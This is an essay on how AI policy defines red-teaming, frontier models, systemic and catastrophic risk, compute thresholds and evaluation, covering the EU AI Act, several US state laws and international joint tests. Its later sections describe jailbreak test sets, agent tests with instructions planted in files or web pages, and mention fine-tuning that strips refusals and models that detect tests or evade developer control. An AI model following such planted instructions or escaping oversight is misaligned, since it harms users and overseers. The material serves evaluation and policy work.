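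"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" argues that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. If the definition covers almost any testing, a company can announce that it has red-teamed a model without revealing what it looked for, how hard it tried or what it fixed, and a regulator who accepts the announcement learns very little. Even companies with experience of red-teaming asked for a clearer definition and concrete guidance in their comments to NIST.

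There is a reasonable case for keeping the word broad. All six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and an official who insisted on one procedure might have prevented some of those discoveries. A broad word also stays usable for longer. The EU–US entry of 2023 requires people, whereas Japan's guide allowed for AI agents two years later. Feffer and colleagues partly agree, calling red-teaming a potentially valuable "big-tent idea" and allowing that companies may use it effectively in private. But they object to relying on so vague a word to reassure regulators.

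The two positions are compatible if the term is used for different purposes. A conference that invites hackers, doctors and linguists to attack chatbots can call all of it red-teaming without causing problems. But a rule that makes red-teaming a condition of release needs to exclude some kinds of testing, or every developer will already have met it. A year later, after more research, Kennedy and colleagues still found that AI red-teaming lacked "a coherent theoretical foundation".

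### What a usable definition must fix

The five activities suggest that a definition of red-teaming needs to include an adversary. A definition in which testers only "often" act as adversaries makes red-teaming roughly the same as testing. A workable version might be "testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find flaws in a specified AI system". This covers the expert probing, the automated program and the contest, and excludes the novice study.

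To settle whether fixed questions count, the definition also has to specify whether testers must be able to change their approach in response to what the model does. Requiring this would make sense, because real attackers don't give up after one refusal. A developer's weekly rerun of last year's successful attacks would then not count as red-teaming, though it would still be useful.

The definition should also specify what is being attacked. A model, the product built around it and the company that runs it are different targets, and a test of one can miss weaknesses in another. In the comments to NIST, some organisations recommended testing both models and systems, and at least one used "red-teaming" to mean testing either one. A rule could cover all three targets if it lists them and testers state in each report which one they attacked.

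It is harder to decide in advance which flaws count. If a government's list is too narrow, testers may ignore a serious problem that nobody expected, and if there is no list, revealing a film's plot counts as much as leaking medical records. The general definition can leave the list open if testers have to state before each exercise which flaws they are looking for and report any others separately. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions for this purpose, ranging from the model version and the threat to costs, results and who is responsible for fixes.

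The definition can also leave open who does the testing. Outside testers avoid the conflict of interest that worried the consumer groups, but they often have no power to stop a release, so lawmakers may want both outside and internal testers. The law can specify "red-teaming by a third party" where it requires outsiders, and "red-teaming" can then keep the same meaning when it refers to testing by a developer's own staff, which CISA's definition does not allow.

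The number of attempts doesn't belong in the definition either, though it can determine the result. Suppose an attack works one time in 20, because the model's answers vary. A team that tries it once has a 95% chance of finding nothing, while a team that tries it 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing it work at least once. The two teams could use the same definition and still publish opposite findings. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to set the number of repetitions and the criteria for success according to the situation and to keep logs, so that a reader can see why two results differ.

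The meaning of "red-teaming" doesn't determine what must happen after testing. Japan's guide calls corrective measures essential, whereas Majumdar and colleagues think an organisation needn't address every risk its red team finds. A regulator could require something in between, such as a written decision on each finding, with a reason for any the company doesn't address. Because this requirement is a duty, the usual drafting rule is to put it in its own clause.

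## Defining by threshold: frontier models and systemic risk

Legislators use the terms "frontier model" and "systemic risk" to decide which developers have duties. If either term is loosely defined, a company may be able to avoid testing altogether, not just choose an easy test as it can when red-teaming is loosely defined. The developer of a general-purpose model in the EU's systemic-risk class must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. If the developer fails to do so, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models just outside the class have much lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright.

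The EU–US experts left "frontier model" and "systemic risk" off their list of terms, and the draft ISO/IEC definition of a foundation model sets no minimum size, so legislators had to set the thresholds themselves. Governments that agree on these terms therefore also agree on whose companies bear the cost.

### "Frontier AI" at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain made frontier AI the subject of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper for the summit, defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The summit texts kept most of that wording but changed the edges:

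| Text | Includes narrow AI? | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | No | "Today's most advanced models" |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes, if its capabilities could cause harm | "Today's most advanced models" |
| Company commitments at Seoul, 2024 | No | "The most advanced models" |

The second row comes from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, were represented at the summit, as was the EU. Under the declaration, a program that only designs proteins could count as frontier AI if it were dangerous enough. The third row comes from the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies accepted six months after the Bletchley summit. These commitments would not cover the protein-design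 program, even if its developer had accepted them.

The word "today's" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the day of the summit, almost any chatbot released in 2026 is beyond the frontier of November 2023. If it refers to the day someone applies the definition, a model can drop out of the class without changing, because a competitor has released a better one. The second reading is surely the intended one, but it is awkward for a testing institute, which could start work on the best model in March and find by May that it is no longer testing a frontier model.

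At the Seoul summit, the governments used the term without defining it. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. China wasn't among the 27 countries. The Paris summit ended in February 2025 without an agreed threshold.

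The sixteen companies had meanwhile promised to set their own thresholds, based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Unlike a compute threshold in a statute, which determines which developers the law covers, these thresholds determine when a company must stop or add protections. Under the commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds and need only take outside input, explain its choice and set limits that someone can check.

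### The Safety Report's choice of "general-purpose AI"

The scientists whom the Bletchley governments asked to assess the evidence used the term "general-purpose AI" instead of "frontier AI". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) covered only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept the term but concentrated on AI at least as capable as the most advanced at the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, left "frontier AI" to the glossary, as "a term sometimes used" for particularly capable AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting with participants from 13 countries, follows the Safety Report's usage.

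A model keeps the label "general-purpose" when a rival overtakes it, because the label describes what the model does and not how it ranks. But the label also fits hundreds of models, including small ones that nobody proposes to regulate heavily. The 2026 edition narrows its subject again by concentrating on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the frontier is now part of the definition of the risk instead of the model.

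The boundary between general-purpose and narrow AI isn't firm either. Bengio and colleagues count programs that predict the structure of biological molecules as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to related tasks such as designing peptides. A company reading the Seoul commitments could reasonably call the same programs narrow.

### Helfrich's objection to the word

Other critics object to the word "frontier" itself. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry body Frontier Model Forum, and the British government used the same adjective for its summit that autumn. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that everyone else should reject it. She objects to the metaphor because colonisers called land a frontier when other people already lived there, and she also questions who benefits when policymakers adopt the industry's description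 of its own products. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) similarly argues that the idea of open territory in American history provided "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation".

*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* acknowledges the colonial connotation of "frontier" but finds "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment. The usual alternatives don't serve this purpose, because "general-purpose" is too broad and "advanced" doesn't suggest that the leading models change over time. The post also warns against limiting AI governance to these models, which is close to one of the critics' worries.

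The metaphor probably matters more in some documents than in others. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that terms can shape policy agendas as well as the enforceability of laws. In a statute with a numerical definition, the legislature could replace "frontier model" with "class A model" without changing any duty. A summit declaration has no such definition, so its readers rely more on the associations of "frontier", and Helfrich's objection is stronger there.

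### How the EU defines systemic risk

The EU AI Act defines three linked terms in the European Commission's official text of *Article 3*. A general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

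None of this tells a developer whether its own model is in the class, so the legislators added a number. Under European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP here is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, and has nothing to do with speed.)

Over time, the compute threshold covers models that no longer fit the description. A 2023 model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train will always be above the threshold, although by 2026 it is far from matching the most advanced models. The legislators addressed this by making the threshold only a presumption. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest it with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also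 designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. In its answers to questions about AI agents, the European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The Act has no compute figure for the broader class of general-purpose models, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied one. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The draft had set the figure at 10²², and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes this as one of several positions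 the Commission changed after consultation. The condition about outputs probably excludes the protein program, even though the Safety Report counts such programs as general-purpose. It also excludes a chess program, however much compute its developer uses.

These are small models by current standards. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines' examples have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The EU has two compute thresholds, one a hundred times the other, with light duties for models above the lower threshold and heavy duties for those above the higher one.

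The higher threshold has been in dispute since at least 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, and it preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. As of April 2026, the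 Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the first formal amendments to the AI Act to 27 July 2026. These simplifying amendments postponed duties for high-risk systems, but the official text as of that day still has the 10²⁵ threshold in Article 51. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models the following month.

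### California, New York and South Korea use a higher line

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The figure comes from the reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order. All developers of such models have to publish certain information when releasing them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

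New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same compute figure, but also required a model's compute to cost more than $100 million. The bill had a separate test for models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which amended the act in early 2026 to follow California's definitions closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

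South Korea's AI Basic Act left the compute threshold to a decree, and both took effect on 22 January 2026. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but a system must also meet conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights.

| Law | Compute line | Other conditions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | Developers can contest; the Commission can add models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
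| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Most duties depend on revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ or more | Advanced technology and serious potential impact | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring an order |

Writers on risk management sometimes treat these classes as equivalent. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) states that its "frontier model" roughly corresponds to both the class in Biden's order and the EU's systemic-risk class. The equivalence reflects what legislators were worried about, but it is a poor guide to who has duties, because the compute thresholds in the order and the EU's rules differ by a factor of ten.

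China has no compute threshold in force. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. These rules can cover a small chatbot with a large audience but don't cover a very large model that a company uses only internally. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI but no threshold either. A voluntary Chinese framework from September 2025 suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it.

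The closest Chinese text to a definition of frontier AI is an unofficial report for the World Internet Conference, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). It defines frontier AI as models at the frontier of capability in general or specialised domains, together with the agents and robots built on them. It explicitly rejects fixed thresholds for parameters or compute, because the frontier also moves with a system's tools and permissions. This definition covers the narrow AI that the Seoul commitments dropped, as well as robots, which no summit text mentions.

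### Working out a model's training compute

Training compute is easy to estimate. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Total training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, about the size of the largest Llama model that Meta released in 2024:

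6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. In the EU, the developer has to evaluate the model for systemic risk, but in California, New York and South Korea the model isn't in the regulated class.

An inspector can check the figure against the hardware used. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and doing useful work 40% of the time. Together they would do 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the training would take about 65 days. If the developer's records show the same chips running for 200 days, the inspector should ask what the chips were used for during the other 135.

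Many newer models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the formula counts only those. Kimi K2, built by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is well below even the EU's threshold, although Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters as the model above.

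### What the count misses

Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements in models came increasingly from refinement after initial training and from extra compute at the time of use. Legislators anticipated part of this. The EU counts compute used to improve a model before release, including for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, and California counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

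The rules also differ in how they count compute when one company modifies another's model. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve it. California's law counts the original run as well as the modifications, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the second company has arguably trained a frontier model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. That limit is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP here, so the second company stays below it.

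A much smaller change can matter more. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/15,000 of its original training compute. That could be enough to remove most of its refusals, but it would barely change the compute counted under either law.

Distillation also complicates the compute count. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model (the teacher) to generate 12 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the small model exceeds the EU's threshold only because of the compute used to generate the text. New York's original bill had a separate rule that would have covered distilled models if the distillation cost more than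 $5 million in compute and the teacher was a frontier model.

A training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses at run time. The 400-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If the user lets it reason for 50,000 tokens first, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in both cases. A law could count run-time compute too, but the total would depend on how customers used the model, and a developer couldn't know it in advance.

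### Three meanings of "systemic"

EU law already had a definition of systemic risk before the AI Act. The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the financial system, defines it as a risk of disruption in that system with potentially serious consequences for the wider economy. Such a risk is systemic because failures spread. If one bank fails, even for an ordinary reason, its creditors may be unable to pay their own debts, and banks that did nothing wrong can fail too.

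The AI Act keeps part of this meaning. It requires that the harm be able to spread at scale, but not that any system break down.

The Safety Report uses "systemic risks" in a third sense, to mean risks that result from widespread use of AI across society. It examines two, the effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues warn that the EU uses the term differently. The EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Safety Report covers all four, but it puts loss of control under malfunctions and the other three under malicious use, not under systemic risks.

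A European official who asks a colleague for "the evidence on systemic risk" could therefore receive a chapter about jobs. The two could easily clear up the misunderstanding in conversation, but it would be harder to notice in a joint statement. If several governments promised to "assess systemic risks", each could keep the promise by studying something different.

### Catastrophic risk by numbers

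American state legislators chose the term "catastrophic risk" and defined it with numerical thresholds. California defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

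New York's original bill used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people, so an attack that injured 60 would have met California's threshold but not New York's. The amendments removed this difference by adopting California's version.

The World Internet Conference report uses "catastrophic" for far greater harm. Qiao and colleagues put catastrophic and existential risks in one category, for consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival. An incident that seriously injured 51 people in one city would not fit that description.

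The table below shows how far these terms diverge. In the scenario, an attacker gets expert advice on a chemical weapon from a chatbot and kills 60 people. The first two rows differ only in the size of the model, and the third replaces the attack with a banking crisis.

| Case | EU systemic risk | Systemic risk in finance | Safety Report's systemic risk | California's catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
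| Chemical attack with help from a model of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same attack with help from a model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Hundreds of banks rely on the larger model, and a shared error starts a bank run | Arguable | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first case, the harm meets California's definition but the model doesn't. The victims' injuries and the chatbot's advice could be identical in the first two rows.

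The bank run falls outside California's definition, however large the losses, because the model hasn't helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. The interim edition of the Safety Report gave a similar example of systemic risk, warning that reliance on a few AI systems could cause simultaneous failures in finance or healthcare. It is less clear whether the EU's definition covers the bank run. The run would have a large effect on the market, but the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and hundreds of banks could get into the same trouble by buying the same faulty spreadsheet.

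California's harm thresholds take more judgment to apply than its compute threshold. A developer can add up computing operations, but before release it has to judge whether a risk to more than 50 people is foreseeable. Two honest experts could disagree about that even if both knew everything about the model. The 50-person threshold does exclude smaller harms, such as a model helping one person commit one murder, which are left to other laws.

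### Numbers or descriptions

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it lets a regulator identify which models to test before anyone has tested them. Taken literally, a pure capability rule requires testing every model to find out which ones need tests. A developer can calculate compute from its plans before training begins, which gives it time to hire staff and tell the regulator. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations also tends to spare universities and small companies, which can't afford that much compute.

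Capability tests also have problems as a basis for legal duties. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. Developers also have little reason to look hard for dangerous capabilities if finding them would bring heavier duties. They have an incentive to understate compute too, but its use leaves traces in electricity bills and chip records.

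However, people are worried about what models can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. The AI Act's recitals reflect this by calling for thresholds that strongly predict capability and risk. Compute becomes a worse predictor as developers find ways to improve models with less of it. A capability description such as "can give expert-level help with a biological weapon" will mean the same in ten years, and it applies equally to a huge model, a distilled one and a small one with good tools.

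The interim Safety Report estimated that the compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in some 20 months. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so a legislature that chooses the higher number keeps its threshold from becoming outdated for less than two extra years.

But the same report estimated that training methods were becoming between 1.5 and 3 times more efficient each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If efficiency doubles annually, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 takes about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026. Legislators would then have to halve the threshold every year to keep covering every model that can do what worried them in 2023, whereas they would have to raise it roughly fourfold a year to keep covering only the few most advanced models.

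Much of the argument about "updating" the EU's threshold ignores the fact that a single number can't track both relative capabilities and absolute risks. France and Germany's position fits the Act's own wording, because "high-impact capabilities" are relative to the most advanced models, and a fixed threshold covers more and more models that no longer qualify. But the weapons risks in the Code of Practice are absolute. A chatbot that can help a novice make a nerve agent is just as dangerous after other chatbots become more capable.

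It makes sense to use compute to decide which developers have to test and report, and capabilities to decide which have to do more. The EU's rules come closest to this, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. But the approach depends on officials using their powers, and the Commission's decision to postpone work on the criteria isn't encouraging. California, New York and South Korea have no comparable way to extend their rules to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

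Governments that disagree about how much to regulate are unlikely to agree on a single compute threshold, but they could more easily agree on how to count compute. If developers reported separate figures for initial training, later refinement and synthetic data generation, each government could add up the parts its law includes and compare the total with its own threshold. The 30-billion-parameter model would then have the same two figures everywhere, 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the text its teacher model generated, even if only the EU added them together.

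## From definitions to test procedures: evaluation

A compute threshold determines which developers must test their models, but it doesn't specify what they have to do. Governments began by defining "evaluation" in the EU–US list. Since then, their testing institutes have worked mostly on procedures, such as how to choose tasks and score answers.

### Three things called an evaluation

The EU–US experts defined evaluation as a systematic judgement of how far something meets specified criteria. Institutes that test AI models often use the word more loosely. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines it in its glossary as "a set of tasks presented to a model".

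Suppose an institute gives a model 100 chemistry questions and the model answers 62 correctly. Under the Network's definition, the questions are the evaluation and 62% is the result. The EU–US definition also requires comparing the 62% with a criterion, such as the 70% a laboratory expects of its assistants. If the EU–US wording could be read to count the answer key as the criteria, almost any test with a marking scheme would qualify as an evaluation.

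A footnote in the guidance mentions a third usage. Many people call one set of tasks a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity, which the guidance calls a "testing run". An institute that tests a model on three question sets has therefore run three evaluations in the Network's terms, one in the third usage, and possibly none in the EU–US sense if it had no criteria for the model to meet.

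The United States hasn't settled on its own definitions either. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* asked the public for definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, although NIST staff had helped define all four terms for the EU–US list three years earlier.

### Benchmarks, attacks, trials and field studies

"Evaluation" also covers research methods that have little in common. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the field lacks a shared vocabulary, and distinguishes randomised trials from benchmarks. A benchmark compares a model's outputs with a fixed test set. In a trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and measure its effect on them. NIST's ARIA programme separates model testing, red-teaming and field testing (GovCIO Media & Research, *NIST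 Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

| Method | Who or what takes part | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A model and a fixed set of tasks | The share of tasks it completes |
| Red-teaming | Adversaries and a model or system | The flaws they find |
| Randomised trial | One group of people with AI and one without | The difference between the groups |
| Field study | People using a system in ordinary conditions | What happens in use |

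A good score on one test doesn't imply a similar result on another. A model could answer 90% of a test's chemistry questions correctly and still be no help to a novice who can't follow its answers.

Trials use criteria set in advance to judge the evidence, not the model. For new causal claims, the guidelines on trials set a significance level of 0.005. A result meets this level if a gap at least as large would appear in at most 1 in 200 trials when AI made no difference. In the earlier example, 20 of 50 novices complete a risky task with a model's help and 10 of 50 complete it without. A standard test gives a probability of about 0.03, which meets the common 0.05 level but not the stricter one. With the same success rates, the researchers would need about 83 people in each group to meet the 0.005 level. That would show only that the model helps, and someone else would still have to decide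 how much help is too much.

The usual name for that help, "uplift", is used no more consistently than "evaluation". According to the guidelines on trials, the research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's institute focuses on what bad actors could do. OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model, without human participants. The French team in one of the Network's joint tests proposed another "uplift" metric, the share of malicious tasks that an AI agent completes.

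### Six aspects of risk assessment

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes avoided these disputes in its first substantive text, the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The statement uses "advanced AI systems" as an umbrella term for what others call frontier AI, general-purpose AI, dual-use foundation models or advanced generative AI. Each member could find its own term in the list, so members did not have to decide whether the four terms cover the same models.

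According to the statement, risk assessments should be:

- actionable, so that the results can guide measures to reduce the risk
- transparent about methods and results, as far as confidentiality allows
- comprehensive, covering many kinds of harm with several methods
- multistakeholder, with views from outside government and computer science
- iterative, with repeats before and after release
- reproducible, so that independent evaluators can check them

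The first item comes closest to the EU–US definition. The statement suggests, as an example, estimating risk against "specified evaluation criteria, such as tolerance levels or thresholds". But it sets no levels and doesn't define "risk" or "evaluation". Members may also adapt any assessment to their own rules, so two institutes could follow all six points and give a model entirely different tests.

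### An objective instead of a pass mark

In February 2026, the members published eight areas of consensus and five open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents them as views on evaluation in general. NIST's announcement, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, limits them in the rest of its title to "Practices for Automated Evaluations". A red team in London might therefore be more likely than one in Washington to think the text applies to its work.

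Several of the eight areas concern reporting. Evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also check the quality of their results, estimate uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and match the test conditions to the evaluation's purpose.

The remaining area, which matters most for the definition, is that evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. This keeps the EU–US idea of fixing something in advance, but evaluators fix a purpose rather than a pass mark. The chemistry test qualifies if the institute first writes down that it wants to estimate the model's knowledge of chemistry. Trying things out to see what happens doesn't qualify, although it may help evaluators find out what to test.

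The open questions were whether evaluators should use "risk models" (theories of how the thing they measure could lead to harm), what to prioritise on a limited budget, what to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems.

### The guidance and its American source

Much of the wording for test procedures came from the United States. On 30 January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2 for comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three sections, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft has its own glossary, and NIST asked which other terms to define. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective from robustness. An agent may cope well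 with unfamiliar conditions and still give different results on identical attempts.

The Network completed its own guidance by July. The guidance has two main parts, with nearly the same titles as NIST's first two sections but with "evaluations" in place of "benchmarks". It leaves out the interpretation of results, and it refers readers to AI 800-2 for detail on almost every topic. It uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation", so readers of both documents have to know that the two terms mean the same thing.

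The guidance defines 27 terms. Most describe settings, records or question formats, but a few affect what a result means:

| Term | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluation | One in which no human directly judges whether each answer is correct |
| Capability elicitation | Experiments to unlock or enhance a trained model's ability, to understand what it can do |
| Measurement construct | An abstract concept that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning |
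| Refusals | Cases where a model refuses to answer or complete a task because of safeguards |
| Rubric | A grading framework with explicit criteria for each scoring level |
| Test item | An individual question or problem |
| Trial | A single attempt at a test item |

Criteria appear again under "rubric", but here they apply to each response. There are no entries for "risk", "verification", "validation" or "benchmark", although the guidance uses "benchmark" throughout.

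The entry for refusals defines them partly by cause, so testers need to know why a model declined. A model that declines because it can't open a file isn't refusing. The entry leaves open whether a partial answer counts as a refusal, which accounted for the difference between the 60% and 80% refusal rates in the opening example. The guidance also excludes refusal tests from its scope, treating them as a form of red-teaming that testers can automate. That classification is debatable, because it is doubtful whether a fixed list of harmful questions counts as red-teaming under Japan's definition.

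The guidance gives "sample" as another name for a test item, but in an earlier joint test the Network counted each attempt at an item as a sample. Its 800 samples came from 40 tasks in two languages, with ten attempts at each. A reader who took samples to be test items would think the test had ten times as many items as it did.

### Ten languages and a new label

The Network ran joint tests while it was writing these texts, and the tests show which words testers needed to agree on. In the pilot of November 2024, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, hallucinations and multilingual ability, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch. They had not yet agreed on common prompting. For the cybersecurity part of the second exercise, they agreed on prompting at the start and used the same software, which saved time when interpreting the logs, according to the International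 Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The language part of that second exercise, in February 2025, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) with 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, 148 were about privacy, and 100 each were about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members translated most or all of the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

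Vij and colleagues used two labels for each response. "Acceptable" meant that the response was safe and relevant without enabling harm, and "refusal" meant that the model explicitly declined. They needed separate labels because in five languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid a direct no, which would have been impolite. If a definition requires an explicit refusal, a model that declines indirectly can therefore have a lower refusal rate than one that declines directly, even if both withhold the same information.

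After testing had started, the testers added a third label, "N.A.", for responses that fitted neither of the first two. Some annotators also changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Safety results in other languages stayed within about 10–15% of those in English, but the Network concluded that it had to revise its rubrics and definitions, even though the testers had worked from detailed guides and discussed the grading criteria thoroughly.

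### When "pass" means refusing and when it means helping

In its third exercise, in July 2025, the Network tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The exercise added Hindi to the languages tested earlier and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The agents tested were a larger, closed model (Model A) and a smaller, open one (Model B). Two other models served as judges alongside human annotators.

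"Pass" had to mean different things for different tasks:

| Task | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | The agent refuses outright | It does all or part of it |
| The user makes an ordinary request, but a file or web page contains a harmful instruction | The agent ignores or refuses the planted instruction | It follows the instruction, even partly, or refuses the ordinary request |
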